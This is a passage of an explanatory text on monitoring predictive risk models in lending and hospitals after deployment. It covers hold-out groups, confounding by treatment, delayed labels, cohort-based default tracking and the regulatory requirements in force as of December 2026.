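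Small starting limits reduce the cost of being wrong. In the earlier lottery, the lender would lose $3,000 on 300 loans of $500 if 10% of borrowers defaulted. With loans of $100 and the same profit margin, it would lose $600. The lender can then raise the limit for people who repay.

Repaying a $100 loan is weak evidence that a borrower will repay a $500 one, because some borrowers will repay the small loan to qualify for the large one and then default. The lender can measure this by raising the limit for a random half of those who repay, and it should not widen the offer until the larger loans are 12 months old.

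### When the model changes the outcomes it predicts

After a model starts to influence decisions, its outcomes become harder to interpret. Consider a model that predicts which patients will fall seriously ill. Of 1,000 patients, it flags 100 who have a risk of 30%, while the other 900 have a risk of 3%. Doctors treat the flagged patients, and the treatment prevents half of the illnesses:

| | Nobody acts on the flags | Doctors treat flagged patients |
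|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who fall ill | 30 | 15 |
| Other patients who fall ill | 27 | 27 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 30% | 15% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 53% | 36% |

The model's predictions were right, and 15 people avoided illness because of it, but it now looks much worse. If the hospital retrained it on these records, the new version would predict a 15% risk for the flagged patients. Doctors who treat only patients above 20% would stop treating them, and the number falling ill would return to 30.

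Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. A score identifies women who should take aspirin, which lowers their risk. A new score fitted to these women's outcomes could badly underestimate the risk of similar women who don't take aspirin.

Refused applicants cannot default, so once the hypothetical lender uses its score to refuse the riskier group, it cannot learn whether the 30% estimate was right. A detection model can instead appear better than it is, as in the earlier example where doctors saw the flags before recording a diagnosis.

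#### Keeping some people outside the model's influence

One remedy is a hold-out group, a random set of patients for whom doctors get no score. These patients receive ordinary care, and their outcomes show what the model should have predicted. They lose whatever benefit the score brings, but a model refitted to a small group will be less accurate for everyone else.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculate the best size from these two costs. In a simplified version, each held-out patient loses one unit of benefit. Everyone else loses 400/n units, where n is the size of the group, because the refitted score is imperfect. For N patients the total loss is:

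loss = n + (N − n) × 400 / n

With 10,000 patients, the best holdout group is 2,000, which gives a loss of 3,600 units. A group of 1,000 or 4,000 gives a loss of 4,600. With 40,000 patients, the best group is 4,000, a tenth of the patients instead of a fifth. Hospitals that pool their patients can therefore hold out a smaller share.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) sets out the objections to hold-out sets. Doctors should use a useful score, but selecting patients at random without consent means withholding it from some for the sake of others. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the refitted model may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Holding out whole hospitals lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but care then depends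 on where a patient lives.

The main argument for a hold-out group is that without one, the score becomes less accurate for everyone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further, arguing that in many circumstances it would be unethical not to hold patients out. Both arguments assume that the score helps patients. Nobody knows whether it does when a hospital first introduces a model, so a hold-out group is easiest to justify then. It becomes harder to justify as evidence of benefit builds up, especially if a missed case could be fatal. Chislett and colleagues doubt that even consent would justify holding out a patient who faced direct harm.

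Staggered starts raise fewer objections because every department eventually gets the model. The departments still waiting serve as a hold-out group until the last one switches. For a lender, the equivalent is the lottery among refused applicants described earlier.

#### Estimating the risk without treatment

If a hold-out group is unacceptable, the hospital can estimate what would have happened without treatment, for example from the flagged patients whom doctors chose not to treat. If doctors treated 80 of 100 flagged patients and six of the other 20 fell ill, the estimate is that 30% of flagged patients would fall ill without treatment. This is right only if the treated patients would have been as likely to fall ill without treatment as the untreated ones. If doctors chose not to treat patients who looked well, the estimate will be too low, and if they treat everyone the model flags, this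 method gives no estimate.

The hospital can also estimate the untreated risk from a known treatment effect. If trials elsewhere found that the treatment halves the risk, the hospital can divide the 15% risk with treatment by 0.5 to get 30%. But if the treatment prevents only a third of illnesses locally, the true untreated risk is 22.5%.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022) describes conditions under which a hospital can monitor a model using only patients who received standard care, without estimating how likely each patient was to be treated. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) uses the example of predicting unplanned returns to hospital to argue that average performance is not always the best thing to monitor. A hospital may care more about limiting how many patients a faulty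 model affects.

### Monitoring with delayed labels

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in live use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table gives three figures for each, from validation, the first six months of use and the period after that:

| What the system predicts | Delay before outcomes arrive | AUC | Calibration slope |
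|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Complications after a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two systems, the calibration slope fell clearly while the AUC barely moved, so a hospital watching only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. Falling calibration was much more strongly associated with an increase in missing inputs and later data than with changes in the patients' characteristics. The hospital can count missing inputs on the day they occur, before it has any outcomes.

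These are associations in four systems at one organisation. Staff also acted on the predictions, and a ward team that responds well to an alert can prevent the intensive care transfer that the model predicted. Successful treatment may therefore explain part of the change in calibration.

The lender can easily miscalculate its default rate because defaults take time to appear. At the end of month 18, it has made 4,500 loans. The 1,500 oldest have reached 12 months, and 75 of them (5%) defaulted. Of the 3,000 younger loans, 60 have defaulted so far. Dividing all 135 defaults by all 4,500 loans gives 3%, which is too low because many young loans have yet to default. Counting only loans with a known outcome gives 135 of 1,560, or 8.7%, which is too high because a young loan's outcome is known only if it defaults. The lender's limit is 8%, so the second mistake would make it stop lending unnecessarily.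 It should group loans by the month it made them and compare groups at the same age.

A running total can then detect a lasting rise in the default rate. Each month, the lender takes the number of defaults in the newest group of loans to reach 12 months, subtracts the expected number and a small allowance for chance, and adds the result to the total, which never goes below zero. With 250 loans a month and a 5% default rate, the lender expects 12.5 defaults a month. If the true rate rises to 8%, there will be about 20. With an allowance of 3.75, the total grows by about 3.75 a month and reaches an alarm limit of 15 after about four months.

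These four months begin only when the first of the worse loans is 12 months old, so by the time of the alarm the lender has made 4,000 loans at the higher default rate. Running the same calculation on payment records at six months would raise the alarm six months earlier, if those records still predict default as they did before. The lender can also cap the number of new loans between checks, which limits the damage however late the alarm comes.

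Few organisations have shown publicly how they do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI after launch, found little direct evidence of how they monitor, adapt or retire models in routine practice.

### What regulators require in December 2026

#### European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need outside certification. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act to delay the high-risk duties, which do not yet apply to either kind of system. According to the National Law Review, the date for credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

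According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the duties for stand-alone systems such as credit scores include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and a formal compliance assessment. Standards explaining how to meet these duties have not yet been published, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay in enforcement gives the standards committee time to finish them.

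The Act does not require buyers to validate a model on their own outcomes before using it. Article 10 requires the provider's data to reflect where and how the system will be used, as far as its purpose demands. A provider could arguably meet this requirement with labelled data from similar places. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor it and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Medical devices must also comply with the EU's device law, which in some cases accepts clinical evidence from an equivalent device.

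#### United States: medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, including software that analyses medical images. Makers bring most devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. The FDA can ask the maker for test results from several hospitals, but it does not ask each buyer to prove that the device works at its own site.

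Some models never go through this review. A 2016 law exempts certain software that gives clinicians recommendations, if the clinicians can check the reasons for themselves. For such models, the hospital's own silent trial may be the only independent check. Since the end of 2022, makers of regulated devices have been able to get a plan for future changes approved in advance, which could cover recalibrating a model as local data arrive.

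#### United States: banks and lenders

On 17 April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced the model-risk guidance that had applied since 2011. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that they also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI and sets no enforceable standards, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

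The guidance allows for banks that lack local outcomes. Validation generally comes before first use, but an urgent business need may justify using a model before it is validated if the bank tells those affected about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. How a bank compares predictions with outcomes depends partly on the available data. The bank may also examine the model's design by comparing it with other models. For a vendor's model, the bank should study how the vendor built and tested it, then monitor it and compare its predictions with outcomes during use.

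Regulation B, the US rule against credit discrimination, lets a lender use a scoring system that someone else developed. If the lender cannot validate the system on its own customers at first, it must do so once it has enough credit experience. A system that fails this test no longer counts as statistically sound for that lender, and only a statistically sound system may use an applicant's age as an input.

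#### World Health Organization

Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays when health workers screen people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. It relies on studies from other places for evidence that such software can tell likely cases from unlikely ones. It advises each programme to choose its own threshold by doing a local study that compares the software's scores with sputum results.
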